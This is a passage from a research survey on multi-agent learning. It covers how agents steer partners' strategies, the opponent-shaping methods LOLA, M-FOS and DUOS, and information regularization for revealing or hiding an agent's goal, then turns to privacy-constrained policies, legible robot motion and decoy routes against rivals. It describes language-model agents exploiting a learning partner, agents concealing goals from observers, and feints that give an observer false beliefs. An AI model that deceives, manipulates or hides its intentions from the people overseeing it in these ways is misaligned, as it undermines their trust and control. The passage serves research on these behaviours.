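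TALENTS (2025) can follow a partner who changes strategy within a game, which LILI and RILI can't do. However, it doesn't plan how to change the partner's next strategy.

### Keeping a partner's strategy stable

An agent could also avoid much of the prediction problem by getting its partner to stop changing strategy. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a volleyball that falls exactly between two teammates. One player can step back every time, so that the other learns to take such balls. This is easier than working out how the other player decides whether to go for them.

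Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), uses LILI's encoder and decoder but adds a reward for stability:

total reward = (1 − β) · task reward − β · distance between the last two strategies

In the version that worked best, the encoder sorts strategies into a few categories, and the distance is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. The weight β sets how much stability matters.

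The clearest benefit came in a game where a speaker names a target in code and the agent has to go there. The speaker keeps the same code if the agent passes close by, and otherwise picks a new one at random. Passing close by requires a detour, which lowers the agent's reward until it has learned the code. SILI began making the detour after about 250 interactions. LILI discovered it after about 1,250, lost reward and gave it up. SILI beat an agent that the researchers told which code was in use, because that agent still had to learn what each code meant while the codes kept changing.

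Stabilising a partner can also lower the agent's task reward. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per interaction with a partner who alternates between two strategies and 0.5 with one who sticks to a single strategy. With β = 0.2, the agent's objective is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28 with the changing partner and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with the stable one, so the agent chooses stability and earns 0.5 instead of 0.6. Wang and colleagues note that stabilising does no harm in the long run if the partner can be kept in one of the strategies that are best for the agent.

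All their tests were simulations with partners who followed a single rule. In Parekh and Losey's later simulations, where the rules changed, SILI did about as poorly as LILI. Parekh and Losey left SILI out of their user studies because LILI had done better in pilot tests and because the people in both tasks kept changing strategy.

### Shaping how another program learns

When the partner is a learning program, its strategy changes according to its learning algorithm. An agent that knows the algorithm can calculate how its own policy will affect the partner's next update. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, even when the two players could cooperate.

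The method that started this line of work is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the agent's and the partner's policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. A *naive learner* improves its own reward as if the other player's policy were fixed. If the partner learns this way with step size η, its next update is

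Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

LOLA chooses θ₁ to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the partner has made that update. To a first approximation, this adds a term to the agent's usual gradient:

η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first derivative measures how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes. The second measures how the agent's policy affects the direction of the partner's learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains a lot if its partner cooperates, and the partner learns to cooperate only if doing so increases its own return. The extra term therefore pushes the agent to reward cooperation and punish betrayal.

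In this experiment, mutual cooperation earned each player −1 per round and mutual betrayal earned −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and learned something like tit-for-tat in 81% of runs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says this surprised the researchers, who hadn't programmed the strategy in.

LOLA requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and it looks only one update ahead. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the partner's parameters from its behaviour. In a game where cooperating means collecting only coins of one's own colour, using these estimates reduced the share of own-colour coins from about 80% to about 60%. *COLA* (2022) also points out that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA.

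Later methods have removed most of these requirements. M-FOS, from 2022, treats a series of games as one larger game in which each move chooses a policy for the next game in the series. This lets the agent plan across many of its partner's updates without a model of how the partner learns.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler and cheaper approach. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of players. With two, the agent replaces its own advantage with

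A₁ + βγ · (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) · A₂

where β now sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.4 and benefits the partner by 1, and βγ is 0.5. If recent play has gone well for the agent and the sum is 2, the result is −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If play has gone badly and the sum is −2, the result is −1.4 and the agent becomes less likely to help. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

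The newest method, DUOS, uses a trained network instead of a hand-written rule to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*). Its training partners included copies of itself, naive learners, and players that almost always chose the same action. In use, DUOS needs only its own payoffs and a record of play, including the other player's moves. It had the best average score in a tournament of five games against established shaping methods, and also the best score when playing itself.

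Weis and colleagues get a similar result without a special shaping method. They took two agents that had learned to exploit an adaptive sequence model and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both cooperated more. Training a model against a mixture of other learners and simple programs also led to cooperation. When the researchers left out the simple programs or told the model who its opponent was, it learned to betray.

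An agent can also shape what its partner believes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) shows that the same mathematics describes both LOLA and an agent that influences others' beliefs about its hidden role.

### Who benefits from steering?

An agent may steer its partner into a strategy that is good for the agent but bad for the partner, as Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) demonstrated in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated games. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the partner's learning.

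The table compares their results with Foerster and colleagues' result for LOLA against a naive learner. Scores are averages per round and can be compared only within a row.

| Game and method | Partner's score without shaping | Partner's score with shaping | Shaper's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, language models** | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
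| **Chicken, language models** | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
| **Stag hunt, language models** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

LOLA took the larger share of the gains but left its partner better off, whereas the language-model shaper left its partner much worse off in the prisoner's dilemma. The partner could have scored at least 1 point per round by always betraying, but the shaper cooperated just enough at first to keep it cooperating, then gradually stopped. Planning over several updates may have made this exploitation easier, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

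The usual reply is that a shared reward limits the harm from steering. If the agent and its partner have exactly the same reward, any steering that raises one's expected total also raises the other's. The stag hunt comes close to this. Both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets less than one who hunts a hare. Without a shaper, both players ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, but with one, the pair consistently learned to hunt stags.

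The reply works only if the reward includes everything that matters to the partner. In the tower study, the robot got a bonus when people chose the block that was easiest for it to reach. Its reward didn't include how easy the block was for the person, so the robot could gain by steering people towards a block that was awkward for them. Xie and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that earns a driver's trust so that the driver will later slow down behind it. Slower traffic near roadworks may well be safer for everyone, but the designers, not the driver, chose that goal.

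SILI's stability reward has a similar problem. It makes the partner easier to learn about, but it can keep the partner in one strategy when the partner would do better by switching. A reward that covers only the current task also ignores lasting effects on the partner, such as whether help from an AI changes what a person learns.

Adding the partner's payoff to the shaper's can leave the shaper open to exploitation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate while its partner betrayed it. Making mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome worked better, and the partner earned 2.86 per round, compared with 1.00 without shaping.

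Weis and colleagues' results suggest that letting the partner shape the agent in return is another safeguard. That may work between similar programs, but a person who has only 30 short interactions with a robot has little chance to learn how to influence it. Loftin and Oliehoek show that one wrong move can permanently end cooperation with some partners, so trial and error is also risky with people.

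The best evidence so far that an agent can steer people comes from RILI's game of tag, in which participants had agreed to play against the agent and were trying to get away from it. Neither of RILI's user studies reports whether people noticed any steering or would have accepted it from a robot meant to help them.

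## How can an agent learn to reveal or hide its goal without knowing who is watching?

The steering methods above need a partner to practise with, but an agent can also learn alone to affect others by making its own goal easy or hard to read. Strouse and colleagues train an agent, Alice, who knows the goal of each episode, in a world with nobody else in it. Bob arrives later and has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice has no model of Bob during training, and the designers need to know only whether he will be a friend or a foe.

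Their method, information regularization, adds one term to Alice's training objective:

J = E[reward] + β · I

I is the information Alice's behaviour gives about her goal, and β is a number the designers choose. Alice gains by revealing her goal if β is positive and by hiding it if β is negative. The size of β sets how much ordinary reward she will give up for this. The sum stands in for how well Alice would do once Bob is there, which solo training can't measure. Strouse and colleagues have in mind cases where practice with others would be expensive or dangerous, such as training costly robots or trading strategies.

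### How much an action gives away

Strouse and colleagues measure the information in an action as in the soup-and-salad example, by comparing Alice's policy for each goal with her average policy over all goals. They call the average the *base policy*:

π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) · π_g(a | s), summed over the goals g

where π_g(a | s) is the probability that Alice takes action a in state s when her goal is g, and ρ(g) is the probability that an episode has goal g.

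The *action information* is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over goals and over the states Alice visits:

I_action = E[KL(π_g(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))]

This is easy to estimate. The program draws a goal, runs an episode, works out the divergence at every step and takes the average.

### Revealing now and revealing later

Improving the action information is harder than measuring it, because a change in Alice's policy has two effects. It changes how much her actions differ between goals in each state, and it changes which states she reaches. The training update therefore has two parts:

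update at step t = A(t) · ∇log π_g(aₜ | sₜ) + β · ∇KL(π_g ‖ π₀)

Here ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the numbers that define the policy. The second part reveals or hides the goal in the present state. The first part makes an action more likely if the rest of the episode went better than usual, and A(t) measures by how much. It counts a *modified reward* at every step:

modified reward = reward + β · KL(π_g ‖ π₀)

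In this way Alice learns to head for places where she can reveal or hide her goal later. Although this depends on where each action leads, she doesn't need a model of the environment. Sampled episodes are enough, because the standard argument behind this kind of reinforcement learning still works when the divergence is added to the reward.

Suppose there are two equally likely doors, and Alice always steps left for one and right for the other. The base policy is then half left and half right, so the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If the step earns no ordinary reward and β is −0.25, its modified reward is 0 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.25. If she instead steps forward for both doors, the divergence and the modified reward are both zero.

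Now give her two routes. The short one takes four moves, and all four depend on the door. The long one takes five moves, and only the last two depend on it. The final move earns 1 point, and each step counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. The short route is worth 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 in ordinary reward and carries 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 bits of discounted information. The long one is worth 0.41 and carries 0.92 bits. The totals are:

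| | No regularization (β = 0) | Revealing (β = 0.25) | Hiding (β = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short route** | 0.51 | 1.25 | −0.23 |
| **Long route** | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Only the hiding agent prefers the longer route. The second part of the update could make the moves on the short route more alike, but Alice needs the first part to discover that another route would reveal less about the goal.

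### When an observer sees only positions

Action information assumes that Bob can see what Alice does as well as where she is. That may be unrealistic for a robot, whose actions are the forces it applies at its joints. Strouse and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, *state information*, which depends only on the states Alice visits:

I_state = E[log₂ (p(s | g) / p(s))]

Suppose Alice spends 30% of her steps on one square when she wants the left door and 10% when she wants the right one. Over all episodes she is there 20% of the time, so finding her there when she wants the left door contributes log₂(0.3 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58 bits.

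Alice can make that square a clearer sign of the left door by visiting it more often when she wants the left door, or less often when she wants the right one. So after an episode with the left door as the goal, the program also adjusts the policy for the right door. This adjustment, called the *counterfactual term*, makes the moves from that episode less likely under the other goal if Alice is meant to reveal her goal, and more likely if she is meant to hide it.

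The episode followed the left-door policy, so the program has to weight it by how likely the right-door policy was to produce the same moves, relative to the left-door policy. If each move has probability 0.9 under the left-door policy and 0.1 under the right-door policy, three moves get a weight of (1/9)³, or about 0.0014. Products like this shrink or grow very quickly as episodes get longer, which tends to make the estimates noisy.

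Using state information also requires counting how often Alice visits each state under each goal. If positions are continuous, an approximate density model would have to replace the counts. Action information needs no counts, so it is simpler to use whenever an observer can see or work out the actions.

### Hiding at no cost

Strouse and colleagues first tried both measures on a 5 × 5 grid. Alice starts on a random square, and the goal is either the top left or the top right corner, with equal probability. She earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 for reaching the other corner, and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall.

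With β = 0.025, Alice turned towards her corner on her very first move. With β = −0.025, she went up as far as she could and turned only when she had to. The routes are equally short, so she lost no reward by taking either. Without regularization, she mixed the two styles in a way that depended on chance during training. The two information measures led to similar behaviour because each action on this grid almost always determines the next square.

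The researchers then froze Alice and trained Bob to reach the same corner. A small network condensed everything he had seen Alice do into a single number, which served as his belief about the goal. They trained five Alices in each condition and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported only the best Bob for each Alice. Relative to Alice's time, Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she hid it than when she revealed it. Hiding the goal raised Alice's share of wins by a similar amount.

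Picking the best of ten Bobs makes for a demanding test of hiding, because Alice has to hide her goal from a capable observer. It may also overstate the benefit of revealing, because a typical Bob may not have used the signals as well. That benefit was small to begin with, as Bob's results with ordinary, unregularized Alices were closer to his results with the revealing ones than with the hiding ones. In a published review of a draft for the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, a reviewer commented on how little the two conditions differed from Bob's side and guessed that the gap would widen on a larger grid (NIPS, 2018).

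### Hiding at a price

In the second game, Alice has to give up some reward to hide her goal. She and Bob each need a key to get through a door, and each can carry only the first key they touch. Alice can choose a key that opens only one of the doors, or a master key that opens both but lies on a longer route. Bob's route is shorter than hers, so if she shows her goal straight away, he gets there first.

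With β = 0 or 0.25, Alice always went for the key that matched her door, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, each of which started from random settings. In those runs, Bob beat or tied her much less than half the time.

This is the better evidence for the method, since Alice accepted a worse result in solo training and did better in the race. The method's main weakness is that Alice failed to find the master key in about half the runs. In those runs, she probably settled on the short route before she had tried the long one often enough to learn its value. The designers also couldn't check from solo training alone whether they had chosen a good β. They used a value ten times larger here than on the grid, and only a race against Bob could show whether the detour was worth it.

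The revealing Alice and the ordinary one behaved alike in the key-and-door game. The game therefore doesn't test whether an agent will give up reward to reveal its goal, which is the more important question for cooperation.

### More information, worse guesses

A real observer may miss some of the information in Alice's behaviour, but even a perfect observer's success doesn't depend only on how many bits her behaviour conveys. Strouse and colleagues argue that, with two goals, raising the information is equivalent to lowering the chance of a wrong guess. This is true for any single observation but not always for the average over many. Suppose one Alice makes her goal obvious in half of her episodes and gives no clue in the rest, while another gives a hint in every episode that points to the correct goal 89% of the time. Both convey half a bit per episode on average, but Bob would guess correctly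 75% of the time with the first and 89% with the second.

The objective can also count the same information repeatedly. With two goals there is only one bit to learn in an episode, but a revealing Alice can collect a bonus for a full bit at every step. One NIPS reviewer pointed out that the draft defined the objective for a single step and then optimised a sum over many steps. The base policy makes this worse because it mixes Alice's policies in the same proportions everywhere. If Alice visits a square only on her way to the left door, an onlooker who sees her there already knows her goal and can learn nothing more about it from her next step, but the formula may still count that step as worth a bit.

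If β is too large, this could stop Alice from ever finishing. With β = 0.5 and the same discount as before, signalling one bit on every step for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 points, while making the final move now is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This didn't happen with the values that Strouse and colleagues used. But, as another reviewer noted, the added rewards don't fade during training, so they permanently change which behaviour is best.

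### What the measure assumes about Bob

Although Alice trains without a model of Bob, Bob needs a good model of her. On the grid, each Bob trained for 200,000 steps alongside a frozen Alice. That is long enough to learn a code specific to her, so the results don't show how well an observer who hadn't trained with her could infer her goal.

Mutual information does not depend on what a signal would normally mean. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that swapping which behaviour goes with which goal leaves the mutual information unchanged. In their example, an interface delivers what a person wants 90% of the time, but never does once someone swaps its two outcomes. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal in both cases.

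Strouse and colleagues' objective is safer than one based on information alone, because Alice still earns her reward only at the correct door. But the reward doesn't determine what her earlier moves mean. If Alice always feints toward the wrong door first, the feint gives a full bit of information to an observer who knows her habits and misleads one who doesn't. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) draws a related distinction between leaving an observer uncertain and giving it a false belief. A penalty on information encourages uncertainty, and would count a consistent lie as revealing the goal.

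Alice also has to know in advance whether Bob is a teammate or an opponent, since the sign of β stays fixed throughout training. If one of each is watching, she can't use a single β to help one without helping the other. One of the NIPS reviewers also objected that there is nothing to reveal if the observer is the designer who set the goal. Revealing the goal makes more sense when the observer is someone else, such as a colleague who hasn't seen the order.

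### How much an agent can reveal or hide

The layout of the world may leave Alice little choice about whether to reveal her goal. If both goals lie in the same direction, one behind the other, the quickest routes to them start the same way, so she can't signal which one she wants without a detour. Another reviewer raised this case and suggested that revealing a goal would also be harder in a noisy world, where actions sometimes go wrong.

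Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate two limits on what an observer can learn about an agent's goal. *Aliasing* is the information lost because different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two distinguishable ways of acting, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal, however carefully the agent acts. *Ambiguity* is the information lost because different behaviours can have the same visible results.

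The researchers measured ambiguity and aliasing in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations with five goals and eight actions. The agent always picked the best action for its goal, and the observer saw only the outcome. On average, the outcome revealed 0.50 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 of the missing bits and aliasing for only 0.14. This supports the reviewer's worry about noise, at least for an observer who sees only the results of actions. However, the agents weren't trying to signal their goals, and agents that were trying might have chosen actions with more distinctive outcomes.

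Hiding has a limit too, because an onlooker can guess that the agent's goal was whatever it achieved, and that guess is right whenever the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals, achieves whichever it has 90% of the time, and can't achieve both in the same episode. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' result implies that the whole episode must reveal at least 0.53 bits about the goal. If the agent always succeeds, it must reveal the full bit. Alice's master key could therefore only delay Bob's discovery of her goal, which was enough because they were racing.

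### Hiding looks like habit

A penalty similar to the one for revealing a goal is also used to help an agent learn several tasks at once. Strouse and colleagues point out that Distral, a 2017 method, keeps the policy for each task close to a shared one so that each task benefits from what the agent learned on the others. Its penalty is almost the same as theirs with a negative β, but Distral uses only the modified reward and leaves out the part of the update that acts on the present state.

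In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) use Strouse and colleagues' objective for hiding a goal. Their agent also learns to follow habits that work for many goals, and departs from them only where the goal makes a real difference to the reward. They call these places *decision states*. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at either end of the crossbar, the only decision state is the junction.

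The program passes the goal through a noisy internal code before it can affect the agent's actions, and it penalises the amount of goal information in the code. The actions can't contain more information about the goal than the code does, so the penalty also limits how much they reveal. Using the code also avoids averaging over all possible goals, which may be impractical when there are many.

Goyal and colleagues trained agents in mazes of two rooms and tested them in larger ones. In mazes of ten small rooms, their agent succeeded almost every time, while a standard agent that also received the goal solved fewer than half. They then used the decision states, where the agent had needed to consult its goal, to help a new agent explore. The new agent received a bonus for visiting these states, and the bonus shrank with repeated visits.

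If the same penalty improves transfer and hides goals, then training an agent to reuse its habits may unintentionally make its goal harder to infer. Rewarding an agent for revealing its goal could likewise make what it learns transfer less well. Both possibilities remain untested, because Strouse and colleagues noticed the link between transfer and competition but didn't explore it, and Goyal and colleagues' experiments had no observer.

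### From goals to private information

*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) extends the method to private facts about a user. For example, an AI assistant that books appointments might reveal its user's health through the times it chooses. Keeping the private fact out of the assistant's input isn't enough, because other inputs may be correlated with it. The observer in this paper sees an action but not the state in which it took place. Unlike a goal, the private fact can affect how the world responds.

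In the first test, an assistant connects its owner to websites for ten steps, using one of four servers. The server that matches the owner's internet address is the fastest, so always picking it reveals the address. The assistant can use the first step to buy a VPN, a service that makes all four servers nearly as good. An ordinary agent revealed 1.38 nats per action, about 2 bits and nearly everything there was to learn. (A nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural.) The agent with the penalty revealed 0.0047 nats. It bought the VPN and then used the same server every time, which is the best possible policy for an agent that must keep the address private.

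Adding noise to an agent's decisions worked less well than penalising it. An agent using a noise-based privacy method still revealed 0.11 nats of information and earned 7.5 points, compared with 0.004 nats and 8.1 points for the penalised agent. The penalty worked better because the agent could plan ahead for a situation where it no longer needed the secret.

Cundy and Ermon's second test shows how this can go wrong. The agent had to keep a drifting particle near the centre of a plane while hiding one of its coordinates. A trained network, the *discriminator*, served as the observer and tried to predict the coordinate. It assumed that the possible values followed a bell curve. The leak it measured fell to zero, but the agent had only learned to hide the coordinate from this one weak observer. A more flexible estimate showed that the actions still gave information away, and more of it later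 in the episode.

Strouse and colleagues avoided discriminators for a similar reason, since choosing one means assuming something about Bob. When there are only a few actions and goals, they can calculate the action information directly from Alice's policies. In larger worlds some approximation is hard to avoid, and it may miss some of that information.

### Observers who remember

Limiting what each action reveals about a secret doesn't limit what a series of actions reveals to an observer who remembers them. Cundy and Ermon show this with a chain of inequalities, in which the information revealed never falls as the observer sees more actions or tries to infer more of the secret's history. They also give a method for limiting the total, but it assumes the observer also sees the rest of the state, so the limit may be stricter than necessary.

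In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose observer knows its policy and watches through unreliable sensors. The agent maximises the observer's uncertainty after the last observation while keeping its own expected reward above a set minimum. Because this uncertainty isn't a sum of separate amounts for each step, they have to calculate how a change in policy would affect the probability of entire sequences of observations.

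One of the paper's examples shows why memory helps an agent hide. An agent has two moves to leave a corridor for one of two rooms, and chance decides which room. The observer wants to know whether the agent ended up in the first room. Each room has a sensor that detects the agent half the time at every step. The agent's best plan is to wait for one move and then go in, so that the sensor has only one chance to detect it. This leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty. An agent without memory can't tell its first move from its second, so the best it can do is decide at random on each move whether to leave. By the paper's formula, that leaves about 0.41 bits. Alice's policy in the 2018 experiments depended only on her goal and current state, so it couldn't include plans of this kind unless the state recorded the past.

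In a small grid world with five sensors, the agent moved in and out of sensor range to hide whether it had finished in a secret location. This kept the observer's uncertainty at 0.89 bits out of a possible 1, while the agent barely met the minimum reward. Hiding where it had started was harder because it had to pass some of the sensors to reach its goal, and the observer's uncertainty was 1.01 bits out of a possible 1.58.

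On a third task, an observer guessed wrongly 38% of the time, compared with about 20% for an agent that only had an incentive to act unpredictably. Like Cundy and Ermon's result with noise, this suggests that hiding a secret takes more than acting randomly.

These environments are still very small. The number of possible observation sequences grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Shi, Udupa and colleagues can use a sample of sequences instead, but they list scaling as an unsolved problem.

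### Games where being read is costly

Two of the NIPS reviewers wanted a game in which hiding is clearly the right strategy, not just something the designers reward. The key-and-door race partly meets this request, and *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) meets it more directly. In that paper, an attacker plans a path using a private, simplified map of its surroundings, and a defender tries to infer the map in order to place barriers in the way. The attacker has no separate incentive to hide its map, but in simulations it learned to do so because hiding it improved its results.

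*InfoChess* (2026) tests concealment in a larger game, where players try to work out the position of the opponent's king. Against programs that moved their king out of view, opponents scored lower and were more uncertain about where the king was. An agent trained by reinforcement learning beat all the hand-designed ones.

In both games, the player that hides has a model of what its opponent can see or infer. The results confirm that concealment can help, but they don't show that training alone with a general penalty on information would have worked as well.

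### Actions as messages

An agent's actions can also carry any message, including its goal. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) introduces a method for this called MEME. It starts from a policy that acts as randomly as it can while still earning a good reward. When several actions are about equally good, the agent's choice between them can carry part of a message. Averaged over all messages, the agent earns the same reward as the starting policy. A single setting controls how much reward the agent gives up to send longer messages.

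*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) studies the same trade-off between reward and communication for a receiver who sees only the resulting states. It shows that the maximum rate at which actions can carry messages is itself a conditional mutual information. This rate limits how much an agent like Alice could convey, and she could reach it only if the receiver can decode the sequence of states.

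An unknown observer may not share a code with the agent. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) argues that rewarding mutual information isn't enough to make agents communicate through their actions. Its agents take turns updating their policies and their beliefs about one another, so that each signal suits a particular partner, whose reasoning may be limited.

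## What changes when the agent has a model of the observer?

An agent with a model of its observer can predict what the observer will believe after each move. Information regularization, by contrast, rewards any difference in behaviour between goals, even one that would mislead an observer who doesn't know the agent. With an observer model, the agent can tell that a feint towards the wrong door will mislead, so it can use the feint against a rival and avoid it with a teammate. How well this works depends on whether real observers reason as the model assumes.

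### Legible motion

Much of this research began with robots that reach for objects while a person watches. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that are often treated as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. If two bottles stand close together on a table, reaching straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either. Swinging wide to the right is less predictable but makes the goal much clearer.

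The observer in their model assumes that the robot moves efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the observer's belief about goal G, after the hand has moved from its start S to its present position Q, as

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is the probability the observer gave G beforehand, C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. A goal looks likely if reaching it by this route costs little more than going there directly. C(S→Q) is the same whichever bottle the hand is heading for, so it cancels when the observer compares goals, and the movement matters only for its progress towards each one.

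The most legible path isn't the shortest, as a reach for one of two bottles shows. The hand starts at 0 on a left–right scale, with the bottles at −1 and +1 and equally far ahead. If the effort of reaching a bottle is half the squared distance to it, the odds in favour of the right-hand bottle are e^(2x), where x is the hand's sideways position. A straight reach for that bottle has x = 0.25 a quarter of the way along and 0.5 at halfway, so the observer is 62% and then 73% sure of the goal. A wide reach that passes through x = 0.75 and 1.25 at the same moments makes the observer 82% and then 92% sure.

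Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by averaging the observer's belief in the true goal along it, with more weight on early moments. Their program starts from the straight reach and adjusts it in small steps to raise the score. This produces exaggerated motion, even though the program has no explicit instruction to exaggerate. The exaggeration is greater when the bottles are closer together. With three objects in a row, the straight reach is already the most legible one for the middle object, because leaning either way would suggest a neighbour.

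In the bottle example, the odds keep growing with x, so the program always gains by swinging wider. Wasted effort has cancelled out of the formula, so the model ignores the possibility that a person might think the robot has broken down. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggeration within such a limit made a robot's goal easier to read, while going beyond it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

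In a separate experiment with 432 people recruited online, some participants watched a video of a reach and stopped it once they thought they knew the goal. The video showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human. On a score that combined speed and correctness, participants averaged 6.75 with the legible reach and 5.73 with the predictable one. Random guessing would have earned 2.5. The type of reach had a small effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

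Other participants rated how well each reach matched their expectations. The straight reach matched better when the dot made it, but not when HERB did. The researchers then asked five more people to describe how HERB would reach for the bottle, and each imagined something different. One thought it would go around the other bottle to avoid knocking it over, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. No single cost function fits all of these observers, even for this simple task.

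### Legible leaders in teams

In a team, a detour can be worthwhile if it saves the partner more time than it adds for the agent. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a leader and a follower have to meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows which. If the leader takes its shortest route, its first five steps fit two exits equally well, so the follower has to trail behind and the pair need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut, and they need 16. In the paper's method, an agent predicts what its teammates believe about its goal and earns extra reward for actions that bring this belief closer to the truth.

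Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested whether a legible leader speeds up a team. They build on an earlier method that gives an agent with goal n a legible reward for taking action a in state s:

legible reward = exp(λ · Qₙ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λ · Qₘ(s, a)), summed over all possible goals m

Qₘ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if its goal were m and it acted as well as possible after this action. The constant λ sets how strongly the observer expects good choices. With λ = 1, an action with a Q-value of 3 for soup and 1 for salad gives a soup-making agent a legible reward of 0.88, while an action with equal Q-values for both gives 0.5. The formula uses only the current action, so it describes an observer with no memory of earlier moves.

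In the first stage of training, all the agents learn to earn as much team reward as they can. In the second, some are frozen and the rest retrain to maximise the legible reward while playing alongside the frozen ones. This lets designers choose any mix of legible and ordinary agents. But every test paired one leader, either legible or ordinary, with one ordinary follower, so it is still unknown how the benefit changes with the share of legible agents.

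The first test was a foraging game in which two agents had to pick up each of six food items together. The leader knew the order, and the follower used Bayesian inference to work out which item came next. Teams with and without a legible leader each played about 250 games on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader averaged 38 steps on the 5 × 5 grid and 54 on the 8 × 8 grid, compared with 39 and 55 for the other teams. Neither difference was significant, but teams with a legible leader were significantly faster on the other five sizes. With a legible leader, followers identified the next item up to one step sooner on grids up to 8 × 8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids, where the leader had more room to choose an informative route.

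In the second test, two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away from them, and the benefit of a legible leader shrank as the grid grew. Teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps on a 10 × 10 grid, compared with 113 for the others. On the 15 × 15 grid both kinds of team took about 135 steps, even though followers still recognised the target sooner with a legible leader. On the 20 × 20 grid both took about 315. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who heads directly for its target gives the prey less chance to cluster. Legibility may have helped more reliably in the foraging game because food, unlike prey, doesn't move while the leader takes a detour.

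### Keeping a rival guessing or sending it the wrong way

An agent can use the same predictions against a rival. It can keep several goals plausible for as long as possible (*ambiguity*) or make a false goal look more likely than the real one (a *decoy*).

In one example, the map is a grid five squares wide and five high. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row. Its real goal is the top right corner, and a false goal is in the top left. It moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and each move costs 1. The rival starts out believing the two goals are equally likely and updates that belief using Dragan and Srinivasa's formula.

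| Route | Total moves | Rival's belief in the real goal after four moves | Move at which the rival first favours the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct:** right 2, up 4 | 6 | 98% | 1 |
| **Ambiguous:** up 4, right 2 | 6 | 50% | 5 |
| **Decoy:** left 2, up 3, right 4, up 1 | 10 | 2% | 8 |

Being ambiguous adds no moves here because going up first is also a shortest route. The decoy adds four moves, but it can draw the rival out of position. A guard that walks to whichever corner looks more likely to be the goal will be in the wrong corner, four squares from the real goal, when the agent has two moves left.

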